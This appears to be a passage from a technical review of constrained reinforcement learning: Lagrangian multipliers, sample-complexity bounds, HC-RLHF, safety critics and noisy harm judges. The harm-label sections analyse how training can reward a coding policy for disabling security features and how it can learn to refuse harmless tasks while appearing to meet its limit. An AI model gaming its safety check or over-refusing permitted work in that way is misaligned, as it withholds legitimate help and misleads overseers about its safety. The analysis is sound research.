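Δ is the measured cost minus the limit, I is the running sum of Δ (kept at or above zero), and ∂ is the increase in cost since the previous batch, or zero if the cost fell. The three K's are weights, and K_I plays the role of η. Adding the proportional term reduced most oscillations to the level of background noise and kept the reward high over a wide range of K_I. In four tasks, with four runs per setting, it lowered the total violation during training as long as K_I was below 0.1. The derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting its limit.

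Both added terms let sampling noise through to the multiplier. The derivative term is noisier because the difference between two independent batches has twice the variance of either one. It also counts only increases, so chance fluctuations raise the multiplier on average. At a constant violation rate of 1%, batches of 100 would show an average "increase" of half a percentage point per batch. Stooke and colleagues smooth both terms, which works well here because neither term accumulates past errors. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) warns that too large a K_D makes the multiplier oversensitive to noise and can itself cause oscillation.

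Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute the remaining lag and overshoot partly to noisy cost estimates. Their method sets the initial limit at the policy's current cost and smoothly lowers it to the real limit, so the multiplier never has to close a large gap at once. By design, this allows some violations early in training. The method also continuously estimates disturbances to the cost, including noise, and corrects for them. On OmniSafe's benchmarks, it reduced the violation rate by up to 74% and the average cost by up to 67%. The stability proof assumes that disturbances change at a bounded rate, which fits a slowly drifting policy better than violation counts that jump from zero to three between batches.

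The problem persists despite this work. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a broadly recognized challenge even for methods with a single multiplier. There is less evidence from language models. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier rose while the cost was above its limit and then fell, but the run had only 20 steps with batches of 16, too few to tell whether the multiplier would have oscillated. Stooke and colleagues' runs are long enough, but they vary the update rule, so they do not show how much of the oscillation comes from sampling noise and how much from the lag of a running sum.

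### Approximate and strict safety

Even with a perfectly tuned multiplier, the sample limits how closely a policy can meet its constraint. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculate how many samples are necessary. They consider a task with S states and A actions, where each step's reward and cost lie between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later steps, so neither the total reward nor the total cost can exceed 1/(1 − γ). The learner has a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action.

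Let ε be the acceptable error. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the learner must find a policy whose total reward is within ε of the best possible and whose total cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. Under *strict feasibility*, the reward requirement is the same but the cost may not exceed the limit at all. The strict version also depends on the *Slater constant* ζ, which is how far below the limit the safest possible policy can bring the cost:

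ζ = d − (lowest achievable J_C)

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of samples are

relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

The relaxed figure is the same as for unconstrained reinforcement learning. For the strict version, Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, any algorithm needs on the order of SA ln(1/4δ) / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples in the worst case. The strict version therefore needs 1/((1 − γ)ζ)² times as many samples as the relaxed one, where (1 − γ)ζ is the safest policy's margin as a share of the largest possible total cost. If that share is 10%, the strict version needs 100 times as many samples.

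The extra factor arises because a small error in the cost can cause a large loss of reward. Suppose the algorithm overestimates the cost of the best policy by ε′, which puts the estimate over the limit. To lower the cost by ε′, it can use the safest policy some of the time. That policy's cost is ζ below the limit, so the algorithm must use it for a share ε′/ζ of the time, and all the reward in that share may be lost. The loss can therefore reach ε′/((1 − γ)ζ). To keep it below ε, the algorithm has to estimate the cost to within ε(1 − γ)ζ, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of that tolerance.

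For the coding assistant, suppose the limit is 1% and the only perfectly safe behaviour is to refuse every request. Overestimating the violation rate by 0.1 percentage points then means refusing 10% of requests unnecessarily. Each task is a single step, so the largest possible cost is 1, and the margin can't exceed 1% because a cost can't be negative. That gives a factor of at least 10,000 in the worst case. The actual factor would probably be smaller, because a cost that is 1 only 1% of the time has a variance of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the pass rate. Adjusting for this reduces the factor to about 400, which still means checking a lot of code for security flaws.

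*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies a learner that must gather its data by running whole episodes of H steps, without a simulator that can start from any state. Its algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes under relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility. The relaxed figure matches the lower bound for unconstrained learning, and the strict figure matches the 2022 lower bound, with H in place of 1/(1 − γ). Exploration therefore does not make the problem fundamentally harder. However, strict feasibility applies only to the final policy. During learning, the algorithm deliberately underestimates costs to encourage exploration, so some of its episodes may break the limit.

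*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives upper bounds on the number of samples needed to learn a near-optimal policy under k constraints. The bounds grow with k when small constraint violations are allowed (relaxed feasibility) and with k³ when none are (strict feasibility).

A constraint also makes it harder to estimate how much reward the best policy can earn. *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dong and Lam, 2019) derives the error of this estimate for large samples. If the best policy is comfortably within the cost limit, small errors in the measured cost do not affect the estimate. If the constraint is binding, meaning that the policy would earn more with a looser limit, the best policy generally chooses at random between two actions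 in one state, with probabilities that put the cost exactly at the limit. Those probabilities depend on the measured cost, so noise in the cost adds a second source of variance to the estimated reward.

For example, suppose a bold way of writing code earns a reward of 1 and violates a safety constraint 2% of the time, while refusing earns nothing and never violates it. If the limit on violations is 1%, the best policy is bold half the time and earns an average reward of 0.5. A team that estimates the bold violation rate from 500 outputs will typically be off by about 0.63 percentage points. If it estimates 1.37%, it will choose to be bold 73% of the time and expect a reward of 0.73. If it estimates 2.63%, it will choose to be bold 38% of the time and expect a reward of 0.38. The expected reward varies by almost a factor of two, although the reward of each action is known exactly. The policy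 with the higher expected reward also has a true violation rate of 1.46%, which is over the limit.

### Safety margins

The natural response is to aim below the limit by an amount that reflects the uncertainty. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) does this for tasks with a small number of states and actions. Its first algorithm starts from a policy known to be strictly safe. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and adds to the estimated cost an allowance that shrinks as the square root of that count grows. A policy is eligible only if this inflated cost is within the limit. The algorithm uses the known safe policy until it has enough data to guarantee that other policies are eligible, then picks the eligible policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate.

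When a safe policy is known in advance, one algorithm keeps every policy it uses within the limit d on expected cost with high probability, even during learning. Staying within the limit sacrifices some reward. If the safe policy has expected cost c₀ and training runs for K episodes, the bound on the total reward lost, compared with always using the best policy, grows in proportion to √K/(d − c₀). Halving the safe policy's margin, d − c₀, therefore doubles the bound. If a safe policy exists but is unknown, a second algorithm tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks over time, which keeps the total violation below a fixed bound however long training continues.

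A language model rarely sees the same prompt twice, so there are no useful counts of this kind, and a team has to test the finished policy instead. If the test finds no violations in n independent outputs, the highest violation rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if none of n independent samples contains a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 3/n. Zero violations in 300 outputs therefore bounds the rate at about 1%. Establishing that a robot hits somebody in no more than one episode out of 10,000 would take about 30,000 episodes without a collision.

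A test this small also rejects many policies that meet the limit. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of producing 300 outputs without a violation, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. To be likely to pass, a policy needs a true violation rate far below the 1% limit.

The rule holds for a policy chosen before the test. If a team tests 20 versions, each with a true violation rate of 1%, on 300 outputs each, the chance that at least one shows no violations is 63%. To keep the overall chance of error at 5%, the team can allow each version an error chance of 0.05/20, which raises the bound to about 6/n. Each version then needs 600 clean outputs instead of 300. The increase is modest because the required sample per version grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions.

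### HC-RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) combines a training margin with a final test. Its method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF and keeps the separate reward and cost models. It splits the prompts into a training set and a test set that the policy never trains on.

During training, the constraint applies to a deliberately pessimistic cost:

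average cost + K × (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ limit

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m

B is the batch size, m is the size of the test set, and t is a cutoff from Student's t-distribution, about 1.3 for a 10% chance of error. The multipliers 4 and 2 are empirical choices. They inflate the margin because training evaluates many policies on the same prompts, which risks the optimizer's curse.

The finished policy then answers the test prompts, and the cost model scores its answers. The policy passes if

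average cost + t × (standard deviation of the cost)/√m ≤ limit

If a candidate policy fails the safety test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the team can go back to its base model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, an error level the team chooses. An unsafe policy can pass only if the upper bound on its cost is below its true cost, and the bound is built so that this happens with probability at most δ. The guarantee does not cover repeated attempts. If δ is 10%, a team that keeps training unsafe policies until one passes could get one through within ten tries up to 65% of the time, even with new test prompts each time.

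The experiments are consistent with the guarantee but hardly test it. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a limit of 0 and a δ of 10%, HC-RLHF returned no unsafe policy in 30 trials. By the rule of three, this bounds the failure rate at about 10%, just enough to support the claim. The trials also resampled their training data from the same pool, so they were not fully independent. The final test never rejected a policy, perhaps because of the margin used in training. With a batch of 64 and 4,000 test prompts, for example, the margin would be about 0.7 standard deviations in training but only 0.02 in the test.

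In another experiment, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 72,000 prompts under five limits, from 0 down to −12, and reserved 4,000 prompts for the test. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Each limit had only one run. The extra caution did not obviously make the model less useful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It judged them more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, a gap that chance alone would produce about 6% of the time.

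The proof assumes that the average cost follows a bell curve. This is reasonable for thousands of varied scores from a cost model, but not for a cost that is either 0 or 1 and rarely 1. Suppose a policy violates 1.1% of the time against a limit of 1%, and the team tests it on 100 outputs. A third of such tests contain no violations. In those tests the average and standard deviation are both zero, so the policy passes, although its chance of passing should be at most 10%. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that works for any bounded cost, but it is very cautious. Bounding a violation rate at 1% with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 outputs without a violation, compared with 300 under the rule of three.

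A more basic limitation is that HC-RLHF certifies the cost model's average score, not actual harm. As in Safe RLHF, very safe answers can offset dangerous ones in the average. HC-RLHF also omits the two loss terms that make zero the boundary between harmful and harmless answers in Safe RLHF, so the cost model's training does not ensure that an answer scoring below zero is harmless. A team could certify with high confidence that the average is below zero without knowing how many answers are dangerous.

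The certificate also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test set, which fails if they find new ways to phrase harmful requests. Even if the prompts stay the same and the scores are probabilities of harm, an error in the average score shifts the real limit. Han proves that if the scorer's average is too high by b and the multiplier settles between its bounds, the true rate of harm equals the limit minus b. With a 10% limit, a scorer that underestimates harm by three percentage points would lead to a true rate of 13%, and a larger test set scored the same way would not reveal the error.

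## Learned estimates of future cost

A count of violations shows how much harm a policy does, but not which actions led to it. A robot that hits a wall at step 80 may have made its mistake at step 70. Constrained methods for control therefore usually train a safety critic, which predicts the cost still to come:

Q_C(s, a) = expected total of discounted costs after taking action a in state s

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as two critics, one for reward and one for cost. An action's *cost advantage* is Q_C(s, a) minus the average future cost in state s. Training makes actions with a positive cost advantage less likely.

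A critic could wait for each episode to end and learn from the actual total. Most critics instead learn from their own later predictions:

target for Q_C(s, a) = c + γ Q_C(s′, a′)

Here c is the cost of the current step, s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's next action and γ is the discount factor. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor and hits a wall on the third step, at a cost of 1, and γ is 0.9. A critic that starts with predictions of 0 first learns a cost of 1 for the third step. On the next pass it learns 0.9 for the second step, and then 0.81 for the first. The predicted cost moves back one step at a time, and so does any error. If the critic's estimate for the third step is 0.5, its estimate for the first step will be 0.405 instead of 0.81.

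The coding assistant doesn't need a safety critic as long as it writes each program in one go, because the judge scores the program immediately. An agent that edits a codebase over a hundred steps would need one.

### Why the estimates come out too low

One reason for low estimates is that costs are rare. A critic learns a cost of zero for a dangerous manoeuvre if that manoeuvre has not yet ended in a collision in its training data. When costs are rare, the estimate is right on average but too low more often than not. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for highway driving with a single cost label at the moment a monitor stopped the episode. The critic's estimates were near zero almost everywhere else, even where the car was already dangerously close to other cars.

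Choosing between noisy estimates adds a second error. Suppose four actions each have a true future cost of 0.10, and the critic's estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the four estimates will average 0.049, about half the true cost. With ten actions it averages 0.023. In general,

E[min over a of (Q_C(s, a) + noise)] ≤ min over a of Q_C(s, a)

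The optimizer's curse recurs here at every step of an episode, and each low estimate becomes the target for the step before it. If every target is too low by 0.001 and γ is 0.99, the errors add up to 0.1.

Many policies don't compute an explicit minimum, but updating them to reduce estimated cost has a similar effect. The update favours actions whose cost is underestimated, especially those that also have a high expected reward. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that this underestimation explains many of the constraint violations that occur while constrained methods are training. They compared critics' estimates with the average cost of 1,000 real episodes under the same policy. The estimates were consistently too low for both CPO and the PID method of Stooke and colleagues.

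Reward estimates have the opposite bias. A policy that maximizes over noisy reward estimates favours actions whose reward is overestimated. Researchers have studied this problem for decades. Because the policy maximizes Q_R − λQ_C, overestimating reward and underestimating cost both make an action look better than it is. Both errors also tend to be largest for unfamiliar actions, so the policy drifts towards actions whose costs are least well estimated. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, each contributes to the inflated score in proportion to its variance. When the error in λQ_C has twice the standard deviation of the error in Q_R, the cost error accounts for 80% of the inflation.

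When an action's cost is underestimated, trying the action corrects the estimate, but only by incurring the cost. Overestimates can persist longer because the policy avoids the actions they apply to.

The problem is worse for *off-policy* methods, which reuse data from earlier policies so that they need fewer new episodes. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that a standard off-policy method severely underestimated cost and frequently violated the safety constraint. They also note that a reward estimate only has to rank actions correctly, whereas setting a multiplier requires an accurate estimate of the cost itself.

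### Raising the estimates on purpose

An early answer was to make the critic err in the other direction. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic to predict the probability of a catastrophic failure, using only a signal of 1 for failure and 0 otherwise. They add a term to its loss:

loss = α × (average Q_C of stored actions − average Q_C of the policy's actions) + ½ × (prediction error)²

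Minimizing the first term raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data. An action that the policy favours but has rarely tried is therefore estimated to be more dangerous. The weight α controls the strength of this effect.

The critic also screens actions before the robot takes them. The robot samples up to 100 actions to find one with an estimated risk below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The threshold tightens as the previous round's failure rate approaches the limit.

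Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks: two navigation tasks with traps, two in which a robot arm pushes a block, and one in which a four-legged robot walks without falling. It had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward. CPO also got close to zero failures per episode, but much later in training. Even with a limit of zero, the conservative critic allowed quite a few failures at first, because it had not yet learned what was dangerous. Stricter limits led to fewer failures but slower progress on the task.

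Wu and colleagues get their caution from disagreement. They train several critics on the same data, starting from different random weights, and use

cautious estimate = mean + k × standard deviation

If three critics predict costs of 20, 24 and 28 and k is 2, the cautious estimate is 30.5. The mean, 24, is below a limit of 25, but the cautious estimate exceeds it. With k at zero, violations rose significantly, and on two navigation tasks the policy never settled within the limit. When k was too large, reward fell.

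The full method, CAL, also adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. The penalty stabilizes the policy, so new data concentrate on the actions the policy uses. The critics' estimates then move closer together, and the safety margin shrinks with no change to k.

Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on a real advertising platform, where a policy bids for advertisers and should meet each one's target return on investment. The data covered 47,244 advertisers over four weeks, and the policy could change only once a week. In the last two weeks, CAL missed the targets 17% to 18% of the time, compared with 19.5% to 23% for four other methods, and advertisers paid more than twice as much in total as under any of the other methods. This is useful evidence from outside a simulator, although a 17% violation rate would be unacceptable if each violation were an injury.

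### When caution hides the danger

The main objection to blanket caution is that it can hide differences between actions. Suppose turning left has a true future cost of 0.1 and turning right has one of 0.6. If a cautious critic estimates 0.8 and 0.9, the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, which weakens the pressure to turn left. Raising both estimates equally would preserve the gap, but a critic that is cautious about everything unfamiliar may raise the safer action's estimate more. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) argue that conservative critics often flatten cost estimates in this way. When the multiplier is also high, nearly every action looks unsafe, and the policy stops improving.

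When Gao and colleagues added a constant of 3, 5 or 15 to the cost estimates, reward fell, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. More recent methods therefore try to raise the estimates selectively. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), which learns from a fixed dataset, raises them for unsafe actions and for actions outside the data.

**MICE.** Gao and colleagues' own method, MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), keeps a memory of states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar states in memory and calculates an extra cost:

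extra cost = √(sum of ξ / (distance² + ξ)), with ξ = 0.001

Before rescaling, the extra cost is 0.95 if all ten are at a distance of 0.1, and 0.1 if all ten are at a distance of 1. The critic's target becomes c + β × (extra cost) + γQ_C(s′, a′), so its estimates rise near places where something has already gone wrong.

MICE adjusts the weight β by comparing the critic's estimate with the costs of sampled episodes, raising β if the estimate is too low and lowering it if it is too high. The weight also shrinks as training continues, so that the estimates can approach the true costs. Gao and colleagues prove that they do, but the proof assumes a finite task, a table of values instead of a neural network, and unlimited visits to every state and action.

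Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which a robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. They ran each method with six random seeds, for 10 million steps per run. MICE reduced violations significantly compared with the PID method and others, with similar or better reward. On the running tasks, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. Its estimates were also much closer to the true costs. A simpler remedy, training two critics and using the higher estimate, reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to the similarity of the two networks' errors. They present these results as learning curves and don't give a single figure for the improvement.

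The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the experimental results. It bounds the next policy's cost by the limit minus the total extra cost, plus a term for how far the policy can move in one update. With the paper's settings (a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum divergence of 0.01 between successive policies), this term is 1,400 times the largest average cost advantage in any state. The term alone exceeds the limit of 25 used in the navigation tasks unless this advantage is below 0.018.

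MICE would also work poorly when harm is very rare. Its memory is empty until the policy has caused harm, and most sampled episodes would contain no violations, so the comparison with real costs would usually lower β.

**The Uncertain Safety Critic.** Bethell and colleagues use uncertainty in place of a memory. For each stored action, they calculate a number u that measures how sensitive the critic's parameters are to that example. A high u indicates that the critic has little other data to rely on. They then multiply the cautious part of the loss by

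weight = log(1 + u) × (2 if the estimated cost is above the batch average, otherwise 1)

High cost doubles the caution only where the critic's uncertainty, u, is above zero, because the weight is zero when u is zero.

A second step is meant to reduce the uncertainty itself. The method takes the most uncertain examples, gives each a target cost averaged from its nearest neighbours, and limits how far the critic can move towards these targets. This works if costs change smoothly, but a narrow hazard surrounded by safe states could get an estimate that is too low.

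Bethell and colleagues report roughly 40% fewer safety violations and an 83% lower error in the cost gradient. They ran each method five times on six simulated tasks. The table gives the average cost per episode during training, then the reward. DDPG is a standard algorithm with no safety mechanism.

| Task (cost limit) | DDPG | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
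| CarGoal1 (1) | 1.05 / 6.57 | 1.02 / 6.60 | 1.03 / 6.56 | 0.96 / 6.55 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 5.36 / 8.74 | 5.65 / 7.54 | 5.28 / 8.65 | 5.05 / 8.84 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 9.50 / 6.20 | 5.96 / 5.12 | 5.57 / 5.48 | 6.02 / 6.38 |
| CarButton2 (5) | 10.30 / 7.51 | 4.04 / 2.48 | 6.49 / 6.45 | 6.32 / 7.69 |
| FetchReach (5) | 8.19 / −4.36 | 3.18 / 1.98 | 3.91 / −1.53 | 3.20 / 3.92 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 21.82 / 5.71 | 0.32 / 3.19 | 2.71 / 4.13 | 0.20 / 3.76 |

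The 40% figure refers to CarButton1, where cost fell 37%, from 9.50 to 6.02. In the shorter conference version, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) state that the comparison is with DDPG. The plain and conservative critics both had slightly lower costs than the new method on this task, so its advantage there was a higher reward at a similar cost. The new method still exceeded the cost limit on four of the six tasks, though only barely on CarGoal2.

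The 83% figure comes from one task, CarGoal2, and compares the new critic with the plain one. The mean squared error of the cost gradient was 0.10 for the new critic, 0.58 for the plain one and 1.95 for the conservative one. This supports the claim that blanket caution distorts the gradient. However, the conservative critic led to more reward and less cost than the plain critic on the same task, so the distortion didn't stall learning there. It was also the best of the three at separating hazardous areas from safe ones.

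Bethell and colleagues then ran each finished policy ten times. With the new critic, the car completed all its tasks, but its average cost was 20.3 on CarGoal2, 15.9 on CarButton1 and 13.6 on CarButton2, against a limit of 5. These averages are rough because costs varied widely between runs. On CarButton2, the plain critic's policy had zero cost because it never pressed the right button, a failure similar to over-refusal in a chat assistant.

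### Exploring with an uncertain critic

Off-policy methods can also explore deliberately, trying actions that might earn more than current estimates suggest. This is risky if the cost estimates are too low. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, a method that reduces this risk. When the estimated cost is within the limit, COX-Q explores in the direction of higher reward, but only as far as the limit allows. If the limit is 10, the estimate is 8 and each unit of movement adds 4, it moves at most half a unit. When the estimate is over the limit, it looks for a direction that would both raise reward and lower cost.

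COX-Q's critics predict a range of possible totals instead of one average. To counter the two biases, the method pools several critics' predictions and discards the highest for reward and the lowest for cost.

In tasks where robots had to obey a speed limit, COX-Q kept the cost incurred during data collection near or below the cost limit for most of training. In navigation tasks, where costs are sparser, the exploration rules made little difference. The critics underestimated cost early on, and the policy exceeded its cost limit in both training and tests. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are sparse, underestimation is the main bottleneck, not exploration. Discarding predictions could also slow learning in these tasks, so they used a cautious average of the worst outcomes instead.

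Li and colleagues also trained simulated cars to drive in traffic. In 2,000 test drives through an intersection without traffic lights, COX-Q had 12 collisions, compared with 18 for a rival exploration method, 23 for CAL and 183 for an on-policy method. While collecting data, COX-Q had 1,123 crashes and off-road incidents, fewer than the rival's 3,589 but more than CAL's 739. They trained each method only once, so the small differences in test collisions could easily be due to chance.

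### What exact costs leave out

Simulated benchmarks are good at exposing a critic's errors because researchers can run the policy a thousand times and measure the true cost. But violations are fairly common in these benchmarks. An unconstrained policy on CarButton1 incurs a cost of 9.5 per episode, whereas a delivery robot might hit somebody once in 10,000 episodes. Methods that rely on uncertainty may do worse when harm is that rare. Critics trained on the same data, with no violations in it, may all predict a cost near zero, so their agreement is not evidence of safety. Wu and colleagues saw a mild form of this on a navigation task with sparse costs, where even their cautious estimate did not overestimate the cost early in training.

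The costs are also exact, because the simulator correctly records whether the car touched a hazard. These experiments therefore don't test how well a critic learns from wrong labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real costs may be noisy, which would put harmless states into MICE's memory. With the coding assistant's judge, about 86% of the flagged outputs would be harmless. Gao and colleagues suggest storing states by their expected total cost instead, which would average out random errors. But that total would itself have to be estimated, possibly by the same critic that the memory is supposed to correct.

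Gelo and colleagues are an exception, because they corrupted the labels on purpose. Their method trains a model to predict, from the start of an episode, whether a monitor will stop it. Each step's cost is the change in that prediction, so a car that gets too close to traffic incurs a cost before the monitor intervenes. On highway driving and a robot-arm task, this cut violations to roughly a fifth. They then moved the stopping point by up to 15 steps and, in a separate test, flipped the labels of 20% of episodes. Violations rose less with their method than with the raw labels or with a classifier that predicts unsafe steps.

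Spreading the cost over earlier steps helps most when the label gives the episode the right total cost but places it at the wrong step. The step costs add up to the episode's label by design, so if someone marks a dangerous episode as safe, its total cost is zero however the model spreads it.

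## When harm labels are wrong

The coding assistant's judge misses 20% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Unlike sampling noise, these errors do not average out over more batches. Their effect depends on whether they are random or systematic. If they are random, the judge is equally likely to miss any harmful output and equally likely to flag any harmless one. If they are systematic, the chance of an error also depends on something else about the output, such as its topic or wording.

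### A weaker penalty

Suppose the errors are random and the designer uses a fixed penalty λ. A harmful output then loses 0.80λ on average and a harmless one loses 0.05λ. Because the advantage subtracts the average score, only the difference matters:

expected penalty for a violation = 0.80λ − 0.05λ = λJ

With λ at 0.5 and J at 0.75, a violation raises the expected penalty by 0.375. Disabling a security feature raises the chance of passing the checks by 0.4. Under a perfect judge, a violation therefore lowers the expected score by 0.1, and training discourages it. Under this judge, a violation raises the expected score by 0.025, from 0.471 to 0.496, so training encourages it even though the judge catches four violations in five.

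Each percentage point of misses weakens the penalty as much as a percentage point of false alarms. Cutting misses from 20% to 15% would raise J to 0.80, and so would eliminating false alarms. Either change would make the expected penalty 0.4, just enough to break even.

The simplest fix is to divide the penalty by J. A λ of 0.667 restores the intended penalty of 0.5, and any λ above 0.533 outweighs the gain from violating. But a larger λ also increases the penalty for each false alarm, and most of the penalties in a batch come from false alarms.

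### A limit that the policy cannot meet

A constraint has a different problem, because it depends on the level of the cost. The share of outputs that the judge flags is

0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.75%

Real violations account for only 0.8 percentage points of the flag rate, so 14% of the flags are correct. If the designer caps flags at 2% of outputs, the policy is far over the cap, although its true violation rate is 1%. Even a policy with no violations would have 5% of its outputs flagged.

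The multiplier therefore keeps rising, even after its first increase makes violations unprofitable again. With a step size of 5, it rises by 0.19 after an average batch, and it would rise by 0.15 even if the policy did no harm. A refusal contains no code for the judge to flag, so it scores 0, while a harmless program scores 0.496 − 0.05λ on average. Once λ passes 10, which takes about 60 batches, refusing every task scores better than writing harmless programs.

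This gets worse if false alarms cluster. Suppose 10% of tasks involve login code, and the judge flags 41% of harmless programs for those tasks but only 1% of other harmless programs. The overall false-alarm rate is still 5%. Refusing a login task scores better once λ passes 1.2, after about four batches. If the policy does no harm and refuses about three-quarters of login tasks, its flag rate falls to 2%, the multiplier stops rising, and the policy appears in the training log to meet its limit.

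*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) proves that false alarms alone do not make a policy unsafe. Its evaluator labels a whole segment of an episode unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. Safe states near unsafe ones can therefore be mislabeled, but unsafe states never are. With enough feedback, the learned cost is an upper bound on the true cost, so any policy that meets a limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost. The proof requires that the evaluator miss no unsafe states, and it does not limit how much reward the policy loses through extra caution.

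### Correcting the count

If the designer knows the judge's error rates, the true violation rate is easy to recover:

p = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / J = (0.0575 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 1%

Equivalently, the designer can turn a 2% limit on harm into a 6.5% limit on flags.

The correction makes the estimate much noisier. Its variance is f(1 − f)/(NJ²), where f is the flag rate. This equals 0.096/N, compared with 0.0099/N for a perfect judge. The designer therefore needs about ten times as many outputs for the same precision, or about 96,000 instead of 9,900 to reduce the typical error to a tenth of p. In batches of 100 outputs, the corrected estimate would be negative 31% of the time.

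The estimate is also sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the designer assumes 5% but the real rate is 4%, the corrected violation rate is −0.3%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 47,500 outputs known to be harmless.

Having people check the flags is much more efficient. If they review every flagged output, which is fewer than six in every 100 outputs, they can remove the false alarms from the count. Dividing the number of confirmed violations by 0.80 then corrects for the misses, and the designer needs only about 1.25 times as many outputs as with a perfect judge.

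One can correct the gradient in a similar way. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that score language models during training. According to the survey, a full correction needs both error rates and gets noisier as J shrinks. A simpler version needs only the rate at which the checker rejects good answers, which one can estimate during training by sending about 10% of rejections to a second, small model. When the checker's wrong rejections depended on the answer's format, this version raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, it added only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Both versions have to come after group normalization, which would otherwise cancel them.

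### Speed or outcome

A common claim is that random errors only slow training down. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive this for GRPO when an unreliable checker's verdict is the only reward. Their "false positive", a bad answer that the checker accepts, corresponds to a miss by the safety judge. Their "false negative", a good answer that the checker rejects, corresponds to a false alarm. J means the same in both settings.

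Let p be the probability of a bad answer. After group normalization, the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad answers by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. In the simplest version of the model, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad answer, p changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is now the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) arises because the gradient is weak when either kind of answer is rare. The other arises because a given change in the parameters barely moves a probability that is already near 0 or 1.

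If J is positive, p falls towards 0; if J is negative, p rises towards 1; and if J is 0, p only drifts by chance. The paper's slogan "rate, not fate" refers to the positive case, where noise affects how long training takes to eliminate bad answers but not whether it eliminates them.

The delay can be long when bad answers are rare. With a perfect checker, σ shrinks along with p, and dividing by a small σ amplifies the effect of the few bad answers that remain. In the long run, p falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. But if false alarms flag 5% of good answers, σ never falls below about 0.22, so p falls only in proportion to 1/t.

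With the coding judge's error rates, the equation implies that reducing p from 1% to 0.1% takes about six times as many updates as with a perfect judge, and reducing it from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 19 times as many. With a judge that had 20% misses but no false alarms, either reduction would take only about 12% more updates than with a perfect judge.

Rad and colleagues tested the model on Python problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with GRPO in groups of eight and randomly flipped a test suite's verdicts. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

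| J | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

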